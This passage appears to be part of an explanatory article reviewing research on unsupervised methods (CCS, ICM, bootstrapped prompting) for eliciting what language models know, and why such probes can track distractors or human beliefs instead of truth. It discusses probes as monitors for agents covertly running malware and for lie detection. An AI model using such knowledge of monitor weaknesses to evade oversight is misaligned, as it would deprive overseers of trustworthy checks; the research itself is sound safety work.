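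Burns replied in a comment on Roger's post that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth. He saw the success of random probes as further evidence that truth stands out in the activations. He had not claimed that CCS finds a uniquely good direction, and he thought it mattered more whether the 20 probes gave the same answers. His view seems right for ordinary questions, on which the probes are all fairly accurate. It is less reassuring for questions nobody can check, because the probes might disagree and we would have no obvious way to choose between them.

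### Weaker results on models that write text

GPT-J is *autoregressive*, meaning it learned to predict each word from the words before it. The models behind today's chatbots generally work the same way, so CCS's modest 61.7% on GPT-J matters more than its 82.1% on UnifiedQA.

Roger found that the results on GPT-J depended heavily on how the text ended. When he added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer, but a probe trained with labels did not. Such additions reduced CCS's accuracy less when he used activations from eight layers earlier. He speculates that the last layer mostly keeps information for predicting the next word, which may have little to do with whether the previous statement was true.

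Later tests of CCS on autoregressive models produced mixed results. Using Llama-2-7b's activations at the answer itself, Schouten and Bloem got at least 99% accuracy on simple facts and translations and 93% on Amazon reviews, but only 59% and 54% on two harder datasets. Wen and colleagues reported 67% on school mathematics problems, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on judging which of two responses is better, even after choosing the best layer and sign. Their own unsupervised method reached 77%, 91% and 68% on the same tasks. Burns described CCS as "more of a prototype than something ready for practice".

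### Checking the probe against negated statements

Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found a loss that produces nearly the same probe as the original CCS loss and, with different settings, may produce a slightly more accurate one. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapts CCS to ranking several items.

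In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) keep the original probe but test it more thoroughly. They pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". In other pairs, one statement directly negates the other. They make two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", so the probe produces four probabilities per pair. Agreeing with the safe statement should get about the same probability as disagreeing with the harmful one.

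One of their measures, the *contradiction index*, is the product of the two "yes" probabilities plus the product of the two "no" probabilities. Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no", and the harmful one 0.11 and 0.89. The index is then 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17. If the probe gave both statements a "yes" probability near 1, the index would also be near 1.

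Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. They then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This changed the index by an average of 0.32 in the larger models, whereas the index differed by only 0.07 between negated and reworded pairs. So the probe was probably responding to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word.

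A probe that gave 0 to all four texts would also get a perfect score of 0 on the index, even though it distinguishes nothing, so the researchers use the index alongside other measures. A good result on all of them would still show only that the probe consistently separates safe statements from harmful ones, not that it has found what the model represents as true.

### Consistency as an eigenvalue problem

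Schouten and Bloem studied why the loss works. On five datasets where CCS did well, it was 87% to 100% accurate. Average accuracy was still between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. Versions that also kept the probe from giving 0.5 to everything did little better, averaging between 58% and 77%.

Besides ruling out this empty answer, the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary more. If they barely vary along some direction, every probability is close to 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. Truth is often one of the directions with more variation, because the researchers built the pairs to differ in it, but the term also favours any other feature that varies a lot.

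Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to this variation. One of their versions looks for the direction with the smallest value of:

average of (s⁺ + s⁻)² / average of (s⁺² + s⁻²)

The ratio is 0 if the two halves of each pair are always exactly opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are always the same. Minimising it is an *eigenvalue problem*, a standard calculation that gives an exact solution and ranks all the other directions. The calculation doesn't depend on a random starting point, unlike CCS, whose accuracy on one dataset ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 attempts. The two versions of this method reached 82% and 73% on that dataset, and were about as accurate as CCS where CCS was reliable.

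The ranking also shows whether the contrast pairs isolate a single feature. For Amazon reviews, one direction was far more consistent than the rest. For COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top direction tracked sentiment, separating unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and did little better than chance at identifying the right answers. For example, when a question asked what happened as a result of a man cutting in front of the narrator in a long queue, it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The second direction identified the right answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

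Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment by reading examples, and could tell that the second direction was closer to the truth because COPA comes with correct answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can fit the CCS loss, so the problem extends beyond COPA. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such features by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters with similar activations and normalising each cluster separately. According to Schouten and Bloem, this made both CCS and PCA more accurate in various settings.

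## Why consistency does not single out knowledge

In COPA, the direction that separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones was more consistent than the one that identified the right answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that the problem is much more general. Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features in a model's activations would be as consistent as its knowledge. Farquhar's team proves that an arbitrary way of sorting the questions into two groups can score as well on the CCS loss as knowledge does. In their experiments, the search settled on the wrong grouping.

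### Any way of sorting the questions fits perfectly

Take any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0). For the proofs, it could be whether the proof is correct, or just as well whether it is typed. Now build a probe that gives the "yes" text a probability of h and the "no" text a probability of 1 − h. Substituting these into the two terms of the loss gives:

- consistency: (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0
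- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or (h + h)/2 = h, so it indicates only whether the question has the property. This proves the first theorem.

Suppose that half of the proofs are correct, and that half are typed regardless of whether they are correct. Three different probes then fit equally well:

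| Property the probe tracks | Loss | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether the proof is correct** | 0 | 100% |
| **Whether grader A thinks it is correct** | 0 | 80% |
| **Whether it is typed** | 0 | 50% |

With ten proofs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign "yes" and "no". For each assignment, some probe has zero loss, but only one assignment is right about every proof. The designer of a payment rule faced much the same difficulty with signals that take little effort to obtain, since a rule based only on reports can't favour the relevant signal over an irrelevant one.

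A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem starts from any probe. For any set of answers we choose, we can build a new probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, we replace its probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Relabelling changed every answer at once and left two candidates, but this construction can change the answers to any subset of the questions.

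The second theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. If a probe assigns a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05, but flipping them to 0.1 and 0.8 reduces it to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the confidence term, which makes the loss 0.02 in both cases.

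Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can express it. A linear probe can only use what the model encodes along some direction, and most of the 1,024 groupings probably don't match anything in the activations. This restriction rules out little on the training questions, because a probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any pattern of answers to 600 questions, but such a pattern would be unlikely to carry over to new questions.

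So CCS may still find truth in practice, but the loss doesn't explain why it would. What it finds depends on which properties stand out in the activations, and that depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. A property that stands out strongly is called a *salient feature*, whether or not it is related to truth.

### Film reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on three models:

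- T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used
- T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with further training to follow instructions
- Chinchilla-70B, a larger model that writes text one word at a time

They compared CCS with PCA and with *k-means*, a standard method that sorts the differences between contrast pairs into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

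In the first experiment, the models read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the ordinary prompts, all three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting points, did so with 100% accuracy.

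It may seem impossible for a consistent probe to detect the extra word. Both halves of a contrast pair end with the same word, so a probe that responded only to "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. But a probe can have a low loss if it responds to the combination of the label and the word:

| | Ends in "Banana" | Ends in "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Positive" text** | 1 | 0 |
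| **"Negative" text** | 0 | 1 |

Both rows average 0.5, so subtracting each group's average removes the label but leaves this pattern. Truth has the same structure, because "positive" is true of favourable reviews and "negative" is true of unfavourable ones. A stronger correction that removed every such combination would therefore remove truth too. A linear probe can find the pattern only if the model encodes the combination along a separate direction, and the results imply that Chinchilla does.

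The strength of the effect varied by model and task. T5-11B showed a similar pattern on the film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about a passage. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, though some of its CCS probes still learned the extra word. When Chinchilla's task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means mostly still found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the extra word.

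### What Alice thinks

The second experiment replaced the randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" with something real datasets do contain, a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL required several repetitions.

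The probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the label at the end, rather than anything like a belief of Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such a probe would give the same answers. The prompt also included a statement that everyone copies Alice, which makes her opinion useful for predicting the text.

The third experiment removed the explicit opinion. The task was to choose the right topic for a text from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and avoids saying "company", and it gave three worked examples in which she answered correctly unless the topic was a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for the company texts but performed well on all the other topics, so testing them only on those topics would have missed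 the errors.

This result is less general than the previous one, because PCA and k-means remained accurate on the company texts, and T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate with every method. On T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company, even when the prompt left out Alice's opinions.

The fourth experiment compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added no distraction. The first prompt only asked whether an answer was true. The second began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the first prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and T5-11B mostly performed no better than chance.

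Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. This seems too strong, because a prompt can change what the model computes about an answer as well as what the probe detects. In practice, though, a researcher without labels would still have no way to know that the simple prompt was the worst of the three.

They also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence term pulls CCS towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The probes they trained on film reviews with only the consistency term had almost no component along those directions.

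### Other people's beliefs are consistent too

Consistency tests can be stricter than requiring two probabilities to add up to one. For example, they could also require a probe's answers to respect "and" and "or", or to stay the same when someone rewords the question. Stricter tests would probably rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues expect such methods to have trouble ruling out other people's beliefs, because those beliefs pass the same tests. Grader A never calls the same proof both correct and incorrect, so a probe that tracked her opinion would be perfectly consistent, even though she is wrong about 20% of the proofs.

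Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many more, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Neither side has counted these features. Their number may matter less than it seems, because even with only two candidates, "true" and "what experts believe", researchers would have to find questions on which the two differ and know the right answers.

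### Distractions that could occur in real data

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic data. They compared two ways of getting answers when nobody can label the hard questions. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses the hard questions without labels. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* trains on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to the hard ones. Their easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger.

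Besides CCS and PCA, the unsupervised methods included *bootstrapped prompting*. The model labels some examples, the researchers put these labelled examples into the prompt for the next round of labelling, and they repeat this several times. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* and warn that it may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

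The first tests used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to judge which solution was better. The researchers then changed the prompts in one of three ways, choosing at random which solution to favour:

| Change | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| **A professor endorses one solution's answer** | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
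| **One solution has extra punctuation** | stayed within 5 points |
| **One solution is in the past or future tense** | stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the size of the effect and didn't measure it separately. Outside this dataset, a professor's endorsement is also usually evidence that a solution is right, unlike odd punctuation.

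The next tests used distractions that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, the methods' answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. But most methods' answers still matched the political labels better when the question was whether the statement was factually correct. Among the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, only combinations of many PCA directions avoided this.

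A small model may not know whether a politician's claim is accurate. But someone relying on the probe would see confident answers and think they answered her question, when they answered a different one.

The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods, though not bootstrapped prompting, gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness. The wrong answers can't be due to the model missing a fact, since the comment's text contains everything needed to judge it.

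### Training sets with very few mistakes

In the second challenge, one answer is much more common than the other. Subtracting the averages should then leave a probe little to learn from, as in the example where most proofs were correct. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions to the mathematics problems from 0% to 100%.

With only correct solutions in the training set, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set or better, which is hard to explain if truth is a simple on-off feature. The model may have represented some wrong solutions as plausible and others as obviously wrong. Subtracting the average would preserve these differences, and a probe could learn from them. The model may have represented correct solutions as more uniformly right, leaving less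 for a probe to learn from. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

A second dataset came closer to how people might use such a probe. It contained sequences of ten commands that GPT-4o mini, an AI model from OpenAI, had run on a computer. In some, the model was doing its assigned task honestly, while in others it was also trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The probes were trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones.

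The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scored higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. The balance of these examples couldn't affect the probe trained on easy number comparisons, which doesn't use them. That probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight version, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

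Performance was already low with balanced data, so imbalance was only part of the problem. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes the low performance to salient features such as the length of an answer. Even so, a probe could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the style of a weaker model, which had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

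### Questions with no correct answer

Some questions are too hard or too ambiguous for a model to answer, and a good method should give such questions a middling score. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to the mathematics problems with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. Ideally, correct solutions would get very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political opinions something in between.

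They measured this with a figure called *relative confidence*:

(½ × variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all scores, with both halves weighted equally)

Suppose a method gives correct mathematical solutions a score of 1 and incorrect ones −1. If it gives every political opinion 0, its relative confidence is 100%. If it gives half of the opinions 1 and the other half −1, its relative confidence is 50%. If it instead gives every solution 1, correct or not, and every opinion −1, its relative confidence is 0%, because it has only separated mathematics from politics.

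On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. Even at 60%, scores for political opinions would still vary two thirds as much as those for mathematics, if the average scores were equal. A probe trained on labels for both kinds of question, with a target of 0.5 for the opinions, performed well, so the activations contained the information needed to treat the two kinds differently.

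The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting was good at mathematics, but its rounds of labelling made a political leaning look like fact. By the end, it marked every liberal answer as correct, as Canavan and colleagues explain in their post.

This test is the least realistic of the three, as the researchers acknowledge. Few people would mix school mathematics with political opinions, and the obvious difference between them made it easy for a method to go wrong. The political opinions also only stand in for questions beyond the model's ability. Factual questions that the model can't answer would better test whether a method detects when the model doesn't know the answer.

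### Combining probes and adding easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, *ensembling*, combines many probes in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random or based on the leading PCA directions. In one version, they added the probes one at a time. They gave each probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the questions and −1 otherwise, so that probes pointing in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out.

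This works best when the probes make unrelated mistakes. But if most of them partly pick up on whether a proof is typed, adding more probes strengthens the wrong signal.

The second remedy adds the labelled easy questions. One version trains a single probe on both the CCS loss for the hard questions and the correct answers to the easy ones. Another combines the two remedies by giving more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions. A probe that ranks true statements above false ones 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one that does so 50% of the time.

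Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. The PCA ensembles avoided the political distraction in LIAR but not the toxicity distraction in the news comments. On the mix of mathematics and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy questions was less accurate on the mathematics than some simpler methods. Rescaling the probes to give each equal influence made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor's endorsement. On those problems, cluster normalisation didn't noticeably help CCS or PCA either.

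Easy questions can rule out only some candidates. A probe that tracks political leaning should do badly at comparing numbers. But people know which of two numbers is larger, so a probe that tracks what people believe should do as well on these questions as one that tracks truth. Correct answers couldn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator for the same reason.

Work on probes trained entirely with labels supports this concern. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines training data in which the true answer always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained on such data can't tell the two apart, but it still passes tests on similar data. After the researchers added labelled examples in which the two differed, a probe recovered the truth perfectly in their main experiment.

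*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes meant to detect lies. Some existing probes seemed to track whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its answer was, instead of whether the answer was true. The paper's own probe, trained on examples that separated these properties, scored 0.976 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) on a test in which true answers tended to be less likely and less in line with instructions than false ones.

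Both fixes need labelled examples in which the truth differs from its rival. Researchers can write these examples when the rival is instructions or likelihood. When the rival is human belief, they would need questions that people get wrong but someone knows the answer to. Common misconceptions that experts have corrected are one source, but no comparable source exists for mistakes that everyone still makes.

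### Failures that nobody would notice

In all of these experiments, the researchers could see what had gone wrong because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that researchers won't have those answers where unsupervised methods are most useful. For example, someone who uses a probe to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice can't test it on known cases of that kind. The method's weakness may stay hidden until it fails catastrophically. A low loss wouldn't show that the probe works, since even the probe for typed proofs had a loss of zero.

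They recommend testing new methods on datasets with the kinds of difficulty likely to arise in real use. This is sensible, but a method could pass all these tests and still fail on a distraction that the datasets did not include.

The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no correct answers. A researcher can add a word or an opinion to a random subset of her unlabelled questions and see whether the probe's answers begin to follow it. If they do, irrelevant features easily sway the probe. If they don't, she has ruled out only that one feature, and the probe may still be following another that was already in the data.

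## Finding labels that predict one another

In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which uses only the probabilities a model gives to the words "True" and "False" after a claim, not the model's activations. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. A researcher can then use these labels as examples in a prompt, or train the model on them.

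ICM works with *pretrained* models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. These models are good at continuing patterns. If a prompt shows several solutions to mathematics problems, with "True" after the correct ones and "False" after the rest, the model will tend to label the next solution by its correctness. Labels that follow no pattern the model recognises do little to help it predict the next one. If a set of labels predict each other well, they probably follow some concept the model has learned, and researchers hope it is the one they asked about.

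### Scoring a set of labels

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the labels predict each other. ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability of the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

mutual predictability = Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and their labels)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The highest possible score is zero, which requires the model to assign probability 1 to every label.

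Used alone, mutual predictability has the same weakness as paying graders for matching. If graders A and B always say "yes", each report predicts the other perfectly and scores ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the −0.627 for honest graders. Unlike mutual information, mutual predictability doesn't subtract how predictable each report would be without the other.

ICM relies on simple logical rules instead. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The full score is:

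U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

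(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works.) Suppose a model gives the following probabilities, which are invented for this example:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True, True, True, True** | 0.9 | −0.42 | 2 |
| **False, True, False, True** | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 |
| **True, False, True, False** | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 |
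| **True, False, False, True** | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 |

The first row has the best mutual predictability, because a model that has read "True" three times is likely to predict it again. But under that row's labels, lying is both more and less harmless than honesty. The correct labels score best among the rows without contradictions.

The third row swaps "True" and "False" throughout. CCS gives a probe the same loss when its answers are reversed, but ICM can distinguish the swapped labels from the originals because the model already associates the word "True" with true claims.

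The penalty in the formula is too weak to rule out the first row. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so with α at 50 the first row scores 50 × (−0.42) − 4 ≈ −25, while the correct labels score about −45. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step to the search that repairs them directly. When they removed the logical rules on a task comparing two responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

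### Searching for the best labels

Even 100 claims have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. It builds up a set as follows:

1. Label eight claims at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, strongly favouring unlabelled claims that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, given the existing labels.
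4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T).
6. Go back to step 2. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled.

The number T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. This technique, *simulated annealing*, lets the search recover from early mistakes before it settles on a solution.

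If several existing labels are wrong in the same way, a correct new label will fit badly with them and lower the score. Repairing the contradiction before the decision in step 5 gives the search a chance to correct an old label instead of rejecting the new one.

With no starting labels, the model did little better than guessing. When the search started with random labels for every claim, it often got stuck. Wen and colleagues also tried starting with eight labels that were all wrong. This reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The result is encouraging evidence about relabelling, since a few wrong labels did not invert the whole set.

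### Results on benchmarks, blogs and poems

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models. The table shows the percentage of test questions the models labelled correctly after learning from each set of labels. GSM8K is the collection of school mathematics problems, and Alpaca asks which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model already trained extensively on human feedback.

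| | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA** | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| **GSM8K** | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| **Alpaca** | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| **Author's gender** | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Without any examples, the models got only about 60% on TruthfulQA, 48% on GSM8K and 50% on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues thought ICM's results looked "too good to be true", so they copied the data into a new file without the correct labels and ran ICM again. One of them also replicated the findings on a different model with separate code.

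On Alpaca, ICM beat training labels that were noisy because only one person judged each comparison. The test used the majority view of four people, so ICM's lead is less impressive than if it had beaten the best labels people could provide.

For the task in the last row, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was more likely to be by the man. Five people were right only 60% of the time on the test posts. They never contradicted themselves, so logical consistency didn't help them. ICM reached about 80%, which suggests that it can find better labels than people can. But people had little idea of the answer here, so ICM had no strong but mistaken human belief to pick up instead.

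ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM failed because the model didn't associate "better" with mentioning the sun, not because the search was faulty.

### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then trained the assistant to score highly. They trained a second assistant in the same way but with the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

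The ordinary search puts all the labelled examples into one prompt, but these responses were too long to fit. The researchers instead divided the examples into groups. For each group, they trained the model on all the other groups and used it to relabel that group. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one in which the model was most confident.

Another Anthropic reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equal on average. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and coding. Wen, Ankner and colleagues first ran the experiment with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that the ICM assistant did better overall in that version. People's labels thus seem to become more useful relative to ICM on precise tasks that the model hasn't mastered. On two difficult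 test sets, where most reward models were close to guessing, one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% accuracy.

### How much simpler methods recover

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues then investigated which parts of ICM matter. They took the gap between a model with no examples and one with correct labels, and measured how much of it each method closed. For instance, if these models score 50% and 80%, a method that reaches 65% closes half of the gap.

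One of their methods just gave the model examples with random labels. Another, bootstrapped prompting, reused the model's own labels as examples. They ran it for two rounds and repaired contradictions after each.

| | Labels used in a prompt | Labels used for training |
|---|---|---|
| **Random labels** | 53–93% of the gap | 62–96% of the gap |
| **Bootstrapping with logical rules** | 83–100% of the gap | 91–99% of the gap |

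Random labels can help because the examples still show the model what kind of task it is and what an answer looks like. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. On GSM8K, its accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

Neither method calculates mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may still increase it indirectly, since the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. So the results show only that deliberately searching for mutual predictability adds little on these tests, not that it is irrelevant. The results may also somewhat understate ICM's performance, because Shrivastava and colleagues took its scores from the original paper, whose prompts ended with an unnecessary space. Text that ends this way usually continues with a number, and removing the space improved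 the models' accuracy.

The result on authors' gender also looks different in the new tests. The model was already right about 75% of the time without any examples, and about 78% of the time with correct ones. It still beat people comfortably, but it had most of that lead before anyone searched for labels.

The simpler methods also need much less computation. Each step of ICM predicts every label in the current set again, so labelling n claims takes at least about n²/2 predictions, or nearly 33,000 for 256 claims. With a 70-billion-weight model on four powerful graphics processors, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

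These results hold for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, but the unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. When the model kept producing new labels as it trained, accuracy in some runs collapsed to 50–55% after one or two passes through the data. Using a fixed set of labels prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model new things, and that its own labels can't do this. They didn't test ICM at this size.

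### A logical rule that reveals the answers

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Wen and colleagues describe the test's logical rule as preventing two different answers from both being labeled true. In practice, the rule forced two answers to have the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels if they didn't.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all incorrect answers in the dataset, so under the rule either all four are true or all four are false. Since they contradict each other, the model can easily reject the possibility that all four are true, even with no knowledge of Saint Petersburg.

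Such a rule can improve accuracy a lot. Suppose a model judges each of three answers with 80% accuracy, like our graders, and its mistakes are independent. If it can also detect that all three answers share a label, a majority vote of its judgements will label all three correctly with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%.

The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's success on TruthfulQA. When Wen and colleagues removed all the logical rules, the results there got only moderately worse. Bootstrapping without the rules also got closer to the accuracy of correct labels with each round. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't use the correct labels.

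### Runs that collapsed and runs that worked

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code, they couldn't reproduce the original results. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On authors' gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as theirs, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would help, but you can't locate it without correct labels.

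A related method shows the same tendency. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%. In early trials, the model sometimes ended up giving only a narrow set of answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the process can go too far and favour answers that fit together well but are wrong.

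Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to 2,024 everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM reached at least 81% accuracy with each of four models, better than ordinary prompting of the chatbot versions. This suggests that ICM can work for researchers outside the group that created it. But the labels counted as correct were people's moral judgements, so a method scores well on this test by finding common opinion.

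In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict the views of particular groups, such as people in one country or supporters of one party. On a set of international survey questions, examples labelled by ICM led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for examples labelled with the groups' real answers. On a set of American survey questions, the accuracies were 81.9% and 81.0%. Feng had also worked on the original paper.

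They then changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping the share of correct labels the same but making the set less coherent. Accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight percentage points. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their own tasks. So accuracy depends on how well the labels fit together as well as how many are correct.

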